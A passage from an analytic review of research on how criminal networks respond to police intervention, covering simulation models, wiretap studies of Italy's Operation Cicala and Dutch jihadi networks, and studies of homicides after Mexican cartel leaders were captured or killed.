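with ε measured as a fraction of b. When ε is small, this equation can have three solutions. At one nearly everyone is criminal, at another hardly anyone is, and in between is a tipping point. The table gives the solutions for ε = 0.1.

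| c/b | Criminals if crime is established | Tipping point | Criminals if crime never took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.35 | Nearly 100% | 64% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 80% | Under 1% |

If a crackdown persuades 30% of the population to give up crime, the share of criminals falls from about 100% to 70%. When c/b is 0.20 or 0.35, 70% is above the tipping point, so crime returns to its previous level. When c/b is 0.50, 70% is below the tipping point, so crime collapses without further action.

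Punishment has the same uneven effect. With these numbers, crime emerges on its own if c/b falls below about 0.17, but an established market survives until c/b rises above about 0.61. Between those values, a harsher sentence might stop a market from forming in one town and do almost nothing in another where one already exists. Van Elteren and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own simulations.

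The same reasoning supports acting while a network is small, which Duijn and colleagues recommended on weaker grounds. It also explains how several small interventions can fail where one large one would succeed. If crime recovers fully after each arrest, ten arrests made a year apart never reach the tipping point, but ten made in one week might.

However, the 2024 model can't show which members to arrest in this simple case, because everyone has the same ties. Among the other networks that van Elteren and colleagues simulated, denser ones were more resilient because members could more easily find people in the roles they needed. *The paradox of intervention* instead found that sparse networks were more resilient.

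Two differences between the models could explain this. In the 2025 model, members could drop ties that exposed them, and their costs grew with the number of possible organisations. In the 2024 model, the cost of committing a crime did not depend on how many contacts someone had, so extra ties brought partners without extra danger. Whether density protects a network therefore depends partly on whether ties are dangerous.

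### A cocaine group in Naples

Neither of these models includes drugs. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) simulated the daily business of one cocaine group over five years. They took many details from Operation Beluga, an investigation into the Di Lauro clan of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia. Their main source was a 984-page court order, which drew on 172 ledgers that police had seized. In 2010, the arrest of eight senior members severely disrupted the clan.

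The simulated group starts with 44 members, of whom five buy cocaine, five package it and 34 sell it. Buyers decide once a month whether to buy more, based on the stock in hand, the wholesale price and market conditions. Packagers divide the cocaine into quarter-gram doses, and the group sells about 1,900 a day at around €32 each. This brings in roughly €61,000 a day, of which the sellers keep 18%. The cocaine costs about €19,000 at the average wholesale price of about €40 a gram. The rest has to cover wages, bribes, legal fees, rent, support for the families of arrested members and the leaders' profits.

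The group can recruit at most one person per role each day, and only if it can pay them. Buyers are harder to recruit than sellers. If police arrested most of the buyers, the group would probably have enough money to hire others, but its stock might run out before it found them.

Manzi and Calderoni built the efficiency-security trade-off into these routines rather than inferring it from a network's shape. The table compares their security-minded group with their efficiency-minded one.

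| | Security-minded group | Efficiency-minded group |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Waits for favourable conditions | Takes more risks, so buys more often |
| Average stock after the first year | 7.0 kg | 8.8 kg |
| Choosing recruits | Trust and reliability | Skill and current workload |
| Choosing partners for a deal | Mainly past dealings and visibility | Mainly expertise and closeness to other members |
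| Pay for buyers and packagers | Narrow limits | Higher possible wages |

At average sales, the security-minded group's stock would last about 15 days and the efficiency-minded group's about 18 or 19, so the efficiency-minded group would have only a few extra days to replace a buyer. An intermediate group fell between the two.

How members choose partners could matter more for police who want to arrest hubs. In the model, expertise grows with each successful exchange, so members who prefer expert partners should send more and more deals to the same few people. The security-minded group should instead keep dealing with partners they already know. Manzi and Calderoni did not impose a network shape, but these habits could create hubs in the first group and prevent them in the second.

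### Which group survived which arrests

Manzi and Calderoni simulated arresting many members of a drug network at once. They varied the share of members arrested, the number of waves and the timing, then tracked whether the network survived, how many members it had and how much it earned. One scenario standardised the arrests. The other, which they considered more realistic, repeated the arrests at different intensities and let the network's exposure affect when police intervened.

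Efficiency-minded groups did better when arrests were light, but security-minded groups gained a survival advantage as arrests became heavier and when their lower exposure delayed the arrests. These results fit the groups' routines fairly well. A group that recruits flexibly can lose a few sellers and keep earning, whereas a cautious group takes longer to replace them. If police keep making large arrests, the extra sales may be worth less than staying out of sight.

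A modest police operation may therefore do the most harm to the groups least like businesses and leave the most productive ones in place. Long, heavy campaigns may instead remove the groups that sell the most cocaine and leave the cautious ones. Either way, the number of surviving groups is a poor measure of how much cocaine reaches the street.

The advantage from delay needs careful interpretation because the researchers assumed that cautious groups are less exposed. A group that police find later has less time to lose members before the simulation ends. That is a real benefit of secrecy, but it is different from recovering well after an arrest, which is also part of resilience. A scenario in which police strike every group on the same day separates these effects better.

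The Beluga court order supplied figures for only the first two simulated years, and the researchers projected the other three from those trends. Late arrests fall mostly in the projected period, so the results about delay depend on the assumption that the clan grew smoothly. Real drug groups may split, start a feud or lose a supplier in that time.

Manzi and Calderoni's group labels can also mislead. They placed groups on a scale from 0 (maximum security) to 1 (maximum efficiency), and their main analysis used 0.4 for the secure group, 0.6 for the intermediate one and 0.8 for the efficient one. Because the "secure" group is close to the middle of the scale, the comparison provides little evidence about groups that put secrecy before almost everything else.

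A group also keeps its profile for the whole simulation, so an efficiency-minded group cannot become cautious after its first raid. Morselli and Petit, however, saw the Montreal ring reorganise under pressure. If real groups can change in this way, their best strategy might be to trade quickly until the first arrests and cautiously afterwards, which neither profile allows.

Even so, the model helps with a problem in the older evidence on secrecy. Morselli compared a drug ring with the September 11 hijackers, but the two groups differed in both type of crime and network shape, so either could have explained the results. Manzi and Calderoni kept the crime the same and changed only how the group worked. They add that other research does not consistently support a sharp divide between terrorist and criminal networks.

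### Which findings survive a change of assumptions

Scott Duxbury and Dana Haynie's earlier study of criminal network security, from 2019, compared how several predefined types of network withstand attack. Manzi and Calderoni borrowed its measure of a member's visibility but objected that fixed types and general rules for adaptation can hide differences between real groups and the reasons for their resilience. Manzi and Calderoni's own fixed profiles are open to a milder version of the same objection.

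Diviák's street-gang simulation did not use the Amsterdam researchers' payoff rule, yet the gang could still become more cohesive after recovering from arrests than it was before them. Manzi and Calderoni consider the simulation's recovery rules relatively simple, and it did not compare careful groups with efficient ones.

| Model | Set in advance | What can change | What the authorities do |
|---|---|---|---|
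| Dutch cannabis growers (2014) | Rule for finding a replacement | Ties | Remove chosen members |
| Stylised networks (2019) | Type of network | Ties, by general rules | Attack the network |
| Street gang (2023) | Rules for forming ties | Ties | Remove members in nine ways |
| Amsterdam, fixed ties (2024) | Roles and ties | Choice of crime | Reduce the number of criminals or raise the cost of crime |
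| Amsterdam, changing ties (2025) | Roles and payoffs | Choice of crime and ties | Arrest, reintegrate or turn chosen members, up to 20 times |
| Naples cocaine group (2026) | Security or efficiency profile | Members, partners, stock and money | Arrest many members at once, sometimes repeatedly |

The best-supported finding is that a small, isolated intervention often has no lasting effect. This result appears in models where survivors choose replacements by rule, in models where they weigh costs and benefits, and in the 2024 model, where they cannot change their ties. It occurs mainly because all these models allow recovery, either through new ties or through people returning to crime. The models differ in how fast the network recovers and what it looks like afterwards.

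Two quite different models also support the claim that intensity matters. In the 2024 model, a crackdown just short of the tipping point has no lasting effect, while a slightly larger one ends the market. In the Naples model, heavier arrests change which kind of group survives. Police may therefore mispredict the effect of a large operation if they scale up the effect of a small one.

The simulations differ on which structure is safest. Dense networks did better when ties were fixed and sparse ones when members could drop ties, while in Naples the answer depended on the arrests. Police cannot tell from these simulations whether a compact ring or a scattered one will recover faster unless they know how dangerous each extra contact is to a ring's members.

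The claim that arrests increase crime has the weakest support. The cannabis and street-gang studies found that networks could become better connected after arrests, but neither measured how much crime followed. Crime itself rises only in the 2025 model, which counts people who have chosen crime even if they have nobody to commit it with.

The advice to keep intervening does not depend on that claim. The Amsterdam researchers recommend watching how a network changes after each action and adapting the next one, instead of carrying out a single large operation. Duijn and colleagues reached a similar view from a simulation whose members behaved much more simply. Neither simulation shows how long police should wait between arrests. In the 2025 model, each step is one round of decisions, which could represent a day or a month. Only the Naples model measures time in days, and its speed of recovery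 depends on a recruitment limit of one person per role per day, a figure police cannot look up for the group they are investigating.

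## Drug traffickers and jihadists observed before and after real arrests

In the simulations, researchers decided in advance how the remaining members could react to an arrest. Researchers can observe real reactions only if police arrest someone important and then keep watching everyone else, which police seldom do. In Project Caviar, police kept watching but arrested no one until the end. An Italian investigation, Operation Cicala, came closer to meeting these conditions, but only because of a mistake.

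### An arrest nobody had coordinated

Operation Cicala ran from November 2008 to July 2010. Its targets bought cocaine and hashish in Spain and smuggled them into Italy, often in trucks belonging to a man labelled N3 in the research. He was the network's main hub and main broker. He linked suppliers in Spain to wholesale dealers in Italy, and several employees of his transport company also worked for the group.

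Anti-mafia prosecutors in Reggio Calabria were running the Cicala investigation, but their counterparts in Trento also had N3 under surveillance. In June 2009 the Trento prosecutors decided they had enough evidence, and police arrested him. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) attributes the arrest to miscommunication between police forces. The Cicala investigators kept listening to everyone else for another year.

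The arrest in the Cicala investigation came about by accident, which makes the evidence a little better because investigators did not time the arrest to suit the state of the network. Berlusconi identified the network's members and ties from the prosecutor's request to hold the suspects in custody, counting a tie wherever two suspects cooperated in crime by phone or in person. She compared the months before the arrest with two later periods.

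| | Before the arrest | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 217 | 197 | 197 |
| Members | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Density | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average degree | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Highest degree | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Degree centralization | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Clustering | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

After the arrest the network had more members but a quarter fewer ties, and it depended less on its best-connected member. Removing N3 and his 26 ties from the first network would alone lower the average degree from 4.63 to 3.87, which is more than half of the fall that Berlusconi recorded. The rest of the fall could be because the remaining members kept to themselves, although police also had 20 fewer days to record their contacts.

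The arrest disrupted the group's trafficking more than its structure. Before the arrest, the members organised nine shipments of cocaine, each between 5.2 and 14.6 kg, and one 225 kg shipment of hashish. Police seized half of the ten. In the first period after the arrest, the members completed one shipment, of 6.8 kg of cocaine. They organised three more between March and June 2010, and police seized the last, which was 61 kg of hashish. In July police arrested most of the members, which ended the group.

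### Who filled the gap

Because of the arrest, the group lost its Romanian suppliers and the use of N3's trucks. It kept its other contacts in Spain, partly through a man called N4, who lived there and dealt with the Spanish suppliers throughout the investigation. The group began to smuggle drugs by car instead of by truck.

N3's work seems to have passed to several people. One was N2, a trafficker from the same 'Ndrangheta family, who stopped contacting some of the buyers in Calabria directly and exchanged messages with them through N1, who lived there and could arrange to meet them. This protected N2, since those buyers had less to reveal about him, but it made N1 a broker whose arrest would cut N2 off from them. In October 2009, N2's nephew, N82, also became more active and began to link N2 with another trafficker over buying and reselling drugs.

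Family ties did not always lead to a larger role, however. N3's wife and two sons had worked for the group, and all three became less prominent after his arrest.

### What the members said about risk

The wiretaps show that the members feared the police well before June 2009. N3 told another member that "these phones are tapped", and complained when others bought new phones but did not use them. After N2 found a bug, he and N65 agreed to throw their phones away. Most of the tapped lines belonged to 38 people who kept changing their SIM cards.

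Members also spoke in code, calling drugs fish, shoes or a blond woman. The code was easy to break when they used it carelessly, as when N65 complained that the "shoes" were only 70% quality.

According to Berlusconi, neither the precautions nor the content of the calls changed after N3's arrest. The number of calls fell, but the decline began in May 2009, a month before the arrest, so the arrest cannot have started it. The members may have been reacting to seizures, or to signs that police were close to N3.

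A drop in wiretapping cannot explain it either, because police kept adding tapped lines until the end. Members could have moved some conversations to Skype, MSN or public phones, which the transcripts mention a few times. Berlusconi thinks investigators identified most of the new recruits, since members rarely referred to a call that police had not intercepted. She does not rule out that investigators missed some new members and shipments.

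### What the statistical model tests

A sparse network might mean that members were cautious, but it could also mean that few of them needed to talk. To separate the reasons for ties, Berlusconi used an exponential random graph model, which estimates how much each feature of a pair, and of the ties around them, raises or lowers the chance that the pair has a tie. In its simplest form,

log odds of a tie = Σ (estimate for a feature × how much the tie would add to that feature)

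with the rest of the network held fixed. For example, the estimate for kinship before the arrest was 2.58. Since e^2.58 is about 13, the odds of a tie between two relatives were about 13 times those between two otherwise similar people who were not related.

The table gives some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

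| Feature | Before the arrest | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair are relatives | 2.58 (0.55) | 1.93 (0.66) | 3.32 (0.88) |
| Pair belong to the same criminal organisation | 0.98 (0.39) | 1.42 (0.36) | 1.27 (0.50) |
| Pair work at the same stage of supply | 0.59 (0.22) | 0.03 (0.33) | −0.31 (0.37) |
| Member has high status | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.89 (0.31) |
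| Member belongs to the 'Ndrangheta | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.25 (0.18) | −0.79 (0.23) |
| Pair are linked only through others | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.07 (0.03) |

Berlusconi concludes that members came to favour security over efficiency, although they kept working together. High-status members withdrew from daily business at first, and by the last period members passed messages along longer chains. Throughout, members were more likely to have ties if they were related or belonged to the same criminal organisation, which suggests that they relied on people they already trusted.

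The evidence is strong for trust but more mixed for a change in behaviour. The high-status estimate lost statistical significance after the arrest, but it fell only from 0.51 to 0.40, well within the margin of error, and by the last period it was higher than before the arrest. The growth in indirect links is also small compared with its uncertainty.

Berlusconi also treats the lost tendency to work with people at the same stage of supply as a loss of efficiency. But her guide to the model counts working across stages as a sign of efficiency, so this change could equally be a gain.

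The clearest shift is among members of the 'Ndrangheta, whose estimate fell from 0.25 to −0.79. Other things being equal, they went from having slightly more ties than outsiders to having far fewer. This happened only in the last period, more than six months after N3's arrest, when the group had also lost several shipments. The shift supports the idea that the most experienced criminals became more careful, but it doesn't show that N3's arrest was the reason.

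### Whether central members stay central

Comparing three long periods can hide many changes within them, so *The Game is the Game*, by Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, re-examines Cicala using the date of every recorded contact. The data contain 1,344 contacts among 128 people over 612 days. Because this is the same network, the results add detail to the first study but do not independently confirm it.

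The researchers used a version of Katz centrality that respects the order of events. If N1 calls N2 on Monday and N2 calls N3 on Tuesday, news can travel from N1 to N3, but N3's news cannot reach N1 through those two calls. An ordinary network diagram ignores this and treats the route as open in both directions. They calculated everyone's score over 100 days, moved the period forward by a week and repeated the calculation 74 times in all. A clustering method then sorted members into three groups by how their scores changed:

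- Sixteen coordinators stayed fairly central throughout, although some did less towards the end.
- Members who withdrew started with middling scores and had much lower ones from October 2009.
- Members who emerged were mostly unimportant at first and had one or two peaks in the middle of the investigation.

A target list can be tested by checking what happened to the people at the top of it. *The Game is the Game* reports what happened to the ten members with the highest scores over the two years.

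| Top ten by | Stayed central | Withdrew | Emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The top of the network was more stable than these figures suggest. N3 is among those who withdrew, and with at least 26 ties he is almost certainly one of the three in the first row. He lost his place because he was in prison. Of the other nine hubs, six stayed central, two became less central and one became more central. The outer parts changed much faster, since only 27 of the 63 members recorded before the arrest appear in the following period.

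However, police could not have drawn up this top ten in time to use it, because it includes contacts from the whole investigation. A list compiled in May 2009 would probably have held up less well over time. It might have included N48 and N52, two associates of N3 who ranked high at the start but not after his arrest, and it would probably have missed N82, who became important only in October. Police using such a list in early 2010 would have arrested some people who had already drifted away.

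N5's rank changed, and he also went from buying drugs to supplying hashish. Two of his associates became more prominent at the same time. A list that recorded him only as a buyer would have understated what his arrest could achieve.

The dates of these shifts are approximate because each score covers 100 days. For more than three months after N3's arrest, the scores still included some contacts from before it, which may partly explain why the withdrawals appear in October. The researchers also used their judgement to choose the number of groups. They tried two, three and four, and kept three because those results were easiest to interpret. A different choice would change the counts in the table.

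To test whether missing ties would change the rankings, the researchers added ties that police might have missed, with separate probabilities for people under surveillance (65% of the network) and people who were not. The ordinary Katz ranking stayed fairly stable until they had altered about 20% of the network, but the time-based rankings were less certain, especially for people not under surveillance. They did not test the effect of missing people, which was the more harmful fault in *Garbage in Garbage out*.

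Catlin and colleagues suggest that police arrest members who are rising and try to recruit those who are declining as informants. Recruiting declining members seems sensible, since someone like N48 knew the old arrangements and had less reason to protect the new ones. Arresting rising members is harder to do well, because most of the members who emerged peaked only briefly, and nobody could have known at the time whether a rise would last. The coordinators are safer targets because they had stayed central for months. But 12 of the 16 had only medium status, so police who looked for bosses would have overlooked them.

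Police therefore need to date every tie in their network data and rank targets again before each round of arrests. In the cannabis and methamphetamine simulations, the police always knew the current network, so this took no extra work. Real police would have to pay for surveillance between arrests.

### What one network can prove

The study of Cicala covers a single case, which is enough to show that a network can survive the arrest of its main hub and broker, N3, and resume trading within a year. It is much weaker evidence that the arrest caused the later changes, because nobody knows what the group would have done if N3 had stayed free.

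The usual remedy is to compare it with a similar group that lost nobody:

effect of the arrest = change in the group with the arrest − change in the group without one

The average degree in Cicala fell by 1.4. If a similar drug ring without such an arrest had seen its average degree fall by 1.0 over the same months because police were seizing its shipments, the arrest would account for only 0.4 of the drop. The data include no such ring, and neither Berlusconi nor the later study claims a clear causal link.

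Turnover was just as high between the two periods after the arrest, when Berlusconi reports no comparable loss, as it was around the arrest, though the comparison is rough.

| | Around the arrest | Between the two later periods |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded in either period | 104 | 98 |
| People recorded in both | 27 (26%) | 25 (26%) |
| Share of ties recorded in both | 17% | 16% |

This suggests that rapid turnover was normal for the group, or at least for the part of it that police could hear. A study that compared only the first two periods could easily have attributed the turnover to N3's arrest. The fall in shipments is harder to explain as normal, since the group had kept organising new ones while police were seizing half of them. But after several seizures, the members might have run out of money to buy drugs even if N3 had not been arrested.

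A trend that began before the arrest causes a similar problem. Berlusconi uses only one period before June 2009, so her network measures cannot show whether the group was already becoming sparser, though the fall in calls from May suggests it may have been. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026), a study of a cybercrime group, criticizes most research on change in criminal networks for using a few periods of several months or years, chosen to fit the records. Splitting the seven months before the arrest into shorter periods would help, although each would contain fewer calls.

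Berlusconi notes that Duijn and colleagues predicted from simulations that networks would become more efficient after an arrest, whereas the Cicala members became more careful and took months to recover. She suggests that simulations may underestimate how hard it is to trust recruits from outside. She also contrasts Cicala with the drug network that Bright and Delaney studied, which police watched continually but never directly targeted. Its members moved from security towards efficiency as they sought more profit. This contrast is consistent with arrests making traffickers cautious, but the two networks differed in too many other ways for it to settle the question.

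### Two jihadi networks, two results

The first case might be misleading, as a second can show. In *Dynamics and disruption*, Diviák, van Nassau and colleagues (2022) examined two Dutch jihadi networks, of 57 and 26 members, before and after police intervened. They expected the members of both to seek security and hide as well as they could.

They measured how cohesive each network was, how far it divided into separate clusters, and how closely it resembled a dense core with a loose fringe. They also used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which treats the change between two observations as many small steps. In each step, one member may add or drop a tie, and the model estimates which ties members tend to prefer. The method needs most of the same people to appear in each observation, so Berlusconi could not use it on Cicala.

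The larger network became less cohesive after the disruption, and Diviák and colleagues describe its structure as dismantled. The smaller network became more cohesive. A study of only one network could therefore have suggested either that police intervention works or that it backfires, depending on the network.

Yet members of both networks tended to form ties with the contacts of their contacts, which is called triadic closure. They also relied on pre-existing ties, although the article's highlights mention this only for the larger network.

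In the network of nine, the same habit can have opposite results, depending on whether X introduced anyone in one group to anyone in the other before his arrest. If he introduced A1 to B1, then A2 shares a contact with B1, so triadic closure can create a tie between them, and then more ties between the two groups. If he made no introduction, nobody in one group shares a contact with anybody in the other, and closure cannot reconnect them, however strong the habit is. The Dutch networks may have differed for a similar reason. If so, police would need to know who had already met whom before they could predict the effect of an arrest.

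Removing a member with few ties, such as X, raises density even if nobody forms a new tie. This could also account for some of the rise in the smaller network. Measures of structure don't show whether the remaining members went on recruiting or planning attacks, which is what the police most wanted to know.

Where members meet may matter as much as who is arrested. In *Structure, positions and mechanisms*, Van Nassau, Diviák and de Poot (2024) found that two Dutch Salafi-jihadi networks each had a densely connected core whose members often met in places where people were being radicalised. If such a place stays open after an arrest, the remaining members can still meet there and newcomers can find them. A drug ring that passes messages by phone has less of this protection.

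It is even harder to separate the effect of arrests from other changes over longer periods. *Changing Organizational Structures of Jihadist Networks in the Netherlands* (de Bie, de Poot and colleagues, 2016) uses police data from 2000 to 2013 on three networks. Cells with a hierarchy and a clear division of labour gave way to flat, dense networks, and homegrown radicals, who had less status and often lacked expertise, replaced veterans of foreign jihad. The movement could have run short of veterans for reasons other than arrests, such as fewer experienced fighters arriving from abroad. Comparing a Dutch network from the start of that period with one from the end would therefore not show whether a police operation in between had removed the veterans.

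## Mexican cartels after the arrest or killing of their leaders

The studies of Cicala and the Dutch jihadists followed one or two networks and mainly measured their ties. In Mexico, security forces have removed the leaders of several cartels, the country's large drug-trafficking organisations, and researchers have counted how many people died afterwards.

President Felipe Calderón began the campaign against the cartels in December 2006. In March 2009 his government published a list of the 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 security forces had captured or killed 20 of them. Over his six years in office they removed more than 25 leaders and 160 lieutenants, who each ran an area for a leader. Drug-related violence rose by almost 300% over the same period. The removals may have caused some of that rise, but security forces may also have gone after leaders in places where cartels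 were already at war.

### Comparing places with and without a capture

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, tried to separate these explanations. They identified 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government had captured or killed by December 2010, in 73 municipalities. For each municipality they built a synthetic control, the kind of comparison that the Cicala data lacked. This is a mix of municipalities that had no capture and did not border one that did, weighted to nearly match the municipality's homicide record in each of the six months before the capture and each of the five years before that.

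Suppose a town had 10 homicides in one period and 12 in the next, and then police captured a leader there. Of two towns without a capture, one had 8 and 8 homicides in those periods and the other had 12 and 16. Their average is 10 and 12, the same as the first town. If their average is 13 after the capture and the first town has 18 homicides, the estimated effect of the capture is 5 extra homicides, or 38%.

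Death certificates go back further than the government's count of drug-related killings, but they don't record whether a cartel was involved. Calderón and colleagues tested over a million combinations of age groups and sexes and found that homicides of males aged 15 to 39 followed the government's count most closely. They used these deaths as a measure of cartel violence, and all other homicides as a measure of violence against the general population. They left out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of the drug-related killings and which no mix of other places could match.

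| Change in monthly homicides | First six months | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader removed: males aged 15–39 | +36.5% | +19.4%* |
| Leader removed: everyone else | +34.0% | +33.6%* |
| Lieutenant removed: males aged 15–39 | +9.2%* | −8.3%* |
| Lieutenant removed: everyone else | +2.4%* | −3.9%* |

*Not statistically significant.

A comparison limited to places that had a capture, at different dates, gave a similar rise of 31% among young males in the six months after a leader's removal. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the standard error of the 36.5% estimate implies a range from about 7% to 75%. For lieutenants, the range runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 29%, so the study doesn't show that removing them is harmless.

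*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015), an independent study of the same question, found large and sustained increases in homicide where a capture took place and smaller ones elsewhere. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, working-age males accounted for most of the increase, while domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. This makes it less likely that a general decline in living conditions, coinciding with the captures, caused the increase.

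### Deaths in neighbouring municipalities

Calderón and colleagues also found that, in municipalities bordering one where a leader was captured, homicides of young males did not rise overall, but homicides in the rest of the population rose by about 30% in months 7 to 12 after the capture.

The pattern differed in "strategic" neighbours, which had an airport, landing field, seaport, freight-rail crossing or northern border crossing. Calderón and colleagues' estimates imply that drug-related deaths in these places rose by about 86% in the first six months after a leader's removal. The 165% rise they report is relative to ordinary neighbours, where deaths fell by an estimated 30%. Combining the two estimates gives e^(0.975 − 0.354), or 1.86. The effect was significant in the government's data but not in the death certificates.

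By the same calculation, removing a lieutenant raised drug-related deaths in strategic neighbours by about 60%. These removals may therefore cause deaths elsewhere, at a port or border crossing that several groups want.

### Succession, splits and rivals

Most studies in the earlier sections counted it as a success when an arrest broke a network into pieces. In Mexico the pieces have guns and may want the same territory. Calderón and colleagues describe four ways in which removing a leader could lead to killings:

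- Lieutenants fight over who succeeds him, and the cartel may split.
- Rival cartels attack while the group is weak.
- Local cells lose the bosses who kept them in check and turn to kidnapping and extortion.
- The cartel attacks the state, as a warning or to get a rival blamed.

Rivals may hold back for years and then attack suddenly because they have no court to enforce a deal over territory. Suppose a border crossing held by another cartel is worth 100 to a rival, a war for it would cost 40, and the rival has a 30% chance of winning. He would lose 10 on average by attacking, so he stays away. If the capture of the other cartel's leader raises his chance to 50%, he would gain 10 on average by attacking.

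The timing of the deaths fits these explanations fairly well. Cartel violence rose soon after a removal, when succession fights and attacks by rivals should begin, and it spread to the general population in neighbouring places later, as discipline broke down. But the timing doesn't show whether the early violence came from succession fights or rivals' attacks, since both would start early.

A case from Tijuana suggests that it also matters which leader police remove. One faction of the Tijuana cartel, under Teodoro García Simental, favoured kidnapping, while another, under Fernando Sánchez Arellano, wanted to concentrate on drugs. After police arrested García Simental in January 2010, Sánchez Arellano regained control and restrained his subordinates from kidnapping.

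### Crackdowns that move the drug trade

The best evidence that rivals move in comes from Dell (2015), *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, which studied crackdowns in general rather than the removal of particular leaders. President Calderón's party, the PAN, led the campaign against traffickers, and its mayors helped. Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010 with towns where it narrowly lost. Towns that elect PAN mayors by a wide margin may differ from other towns in many ways, but the result of a very close election is close to chance.

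Places where the PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people a year than places where it narrowly lost. That difference is about as large as Mexico's overall homicide rate in 2021. Drug-related violence rose 5.5-fold where the PAN won and doubled where it lost. More than 85% of the violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increases were concentrated in the places most valuable to traffickers. Dell concluded that rivals were trying to seize territory from groups that the crackdowns had weakened.

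Dell also modelled where the drugs went instead. In the simplest version, traffickers take the cheapest road route from the producing areas to the US border that avoids municipalities with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. A richer version adds a cost when several routes share a road. Each election changes the predicted routes. When a municipality acquired a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, which supports the model because Dell had not used changes in seizures to predict the routes. The monthly chance of a drug-related homicide there also rose, from 4.8% to 6.2%.

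These spillovers could bias the other studies. If a capture diverts drugs to distant towns in the synthetic control, homicides rise there too, and the capture looks less harmful than it was. Calderón and colleagues excluded bordering municipalities but not distant ones on alternative routes. The bias is probably modest, since Dell found that the spillovers were typically small compared with the direct effects.

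### The government's case

Alejandro Poiré, the president's security spokesman and later interior minister, and María Teresa Martínez argued in 2011 that fights between cartels explained the killings and that the government intervened where violence was already escalating. Calderón and colleagues tested this and found that homicide trends before a leader's capture closely matched those in the synthetic controls. This answers much of the objection, but a split within a cartel could still cause both the capture and the killings. If one faction betrays its leader to the police just before trying to take over, earlier homicide figures would not show the split.

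The president also argued that removing leaders did not increase violence in states that were already among the most dangerous, according to the cartel blog Borderland Beat (2012). The blog presents the campaign against the Zetas as evidence that the strategy worked. But the Zetas began as the armed wing of the Gulf cartel and broke away in 2010, so they are also an example of the splits that critics feared.

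Two findings are better arguments for the policy. The Cato Institute brief reports that the first major military operations did not increase homicides, although this suggests that the captures were more responsible for the later rise. Calderón and colleagues cite research showing that drug seizures in Colombia raised cocaine prices, which gave Mexican cartels more reason to fight over routes. Some of the national increase in homicides would therefore have happened without the captures.

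*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues on theoretical grounds that removing a leader should weaken a criminal group and reduce violence for a time, before the group fragments. But in the homicide data from 2006 to 2010, the clearest increase came in the first six months after a leader's removal.

Studies of militant groups also disagree, partly because they ask different questions over different periods. As Calderón and colleagues summarise them, Jordan (2009) found that removing leaders often prolonged the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved, whereas Price (2012) followed terrorist groups over a longer period and found that groups that lost leaders were more likely to end. If a group ends five years after losing its leader, the policy looks like a failure to researchers who check after two years, but a success to those who know that similar groups usually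 last 15. Groups also differ in how much they depend on a leader, and governments don't choose targets at random. Johnston (2012) addressed this selection problem by comparing successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, and found that insurgencies were more likely to end, and attacks to fall, after a success. Price expects removal to work when a leader is both essential and hard to replace. Cartel leaders may be easy to replace, because cartels attract members mainly through profit and so have many potential leaders.

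### Sinaloa since 2024 and Jalisco since 2026

In July 2024, US authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel. His faction then went to war with the sons of the cartel's other former leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who was already in a US prison. Lister and Correa (2026), in *Will the killing of ‘El Mencho’ set off turf wars and narco-terrorism*, attribute the conflict partly to the lack of a clear family successor. The rival Jalisco cartel expanded rapidly during the disarray and allied itself with part of Sinaloa to deepen the split.

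On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed the Jalisco cartel's founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho. The cartel retaliated almost at once. The Week's *What’s next for Mexico after a powerful cartel leader’s death?* describes gunmen burning shops and banks and blocking highways in several parts of the country. David Saucedo, a security analyst, told Lister and Correa that four commanders might fight for control, although he thought a negotiated handover was possible. Four years before the killing, a faction in the state of Colima had left the cartel because it believed El Mencho was dead, and weeks of violence followed.

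No larger split of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) seems to have followed El Mencho's death. In June, Mexico's security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, said that the cartel still had its regional leaders (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). By August, power had reportedly concentrated in El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González (Calibre800, 2026, *A seis meses de la muerte de 'El Mencho'*). In October, Alcántara Contreras (2026, *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?*) described a US report that the cartel had avoided an internal split.

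García Harfuch also said El Mencho was the direct link to Guzmán's sons. If so, he was a broker between two cartels as well as the head of one. His death might then have damaged the alliance more than it damaged his own organisation, whose regional commanders could keep working.

It is much less clear whether Mencho's death reduced violence. Yberry (2026) claims in *¿Qué tanto influye la muerte de "Mencho" en la reducción de violencia* that crime fell in Jalisco as the cartel reorganised, but the article appeared on Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and nobody has yet compared the state with a synthetic control. Even if crime did fall, this would not contradict the earlier studies, because they estimate an average effect across many removals, and one cartel with strong regional commanders could easily differ from that average.

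### Estimating how many people work for cartels

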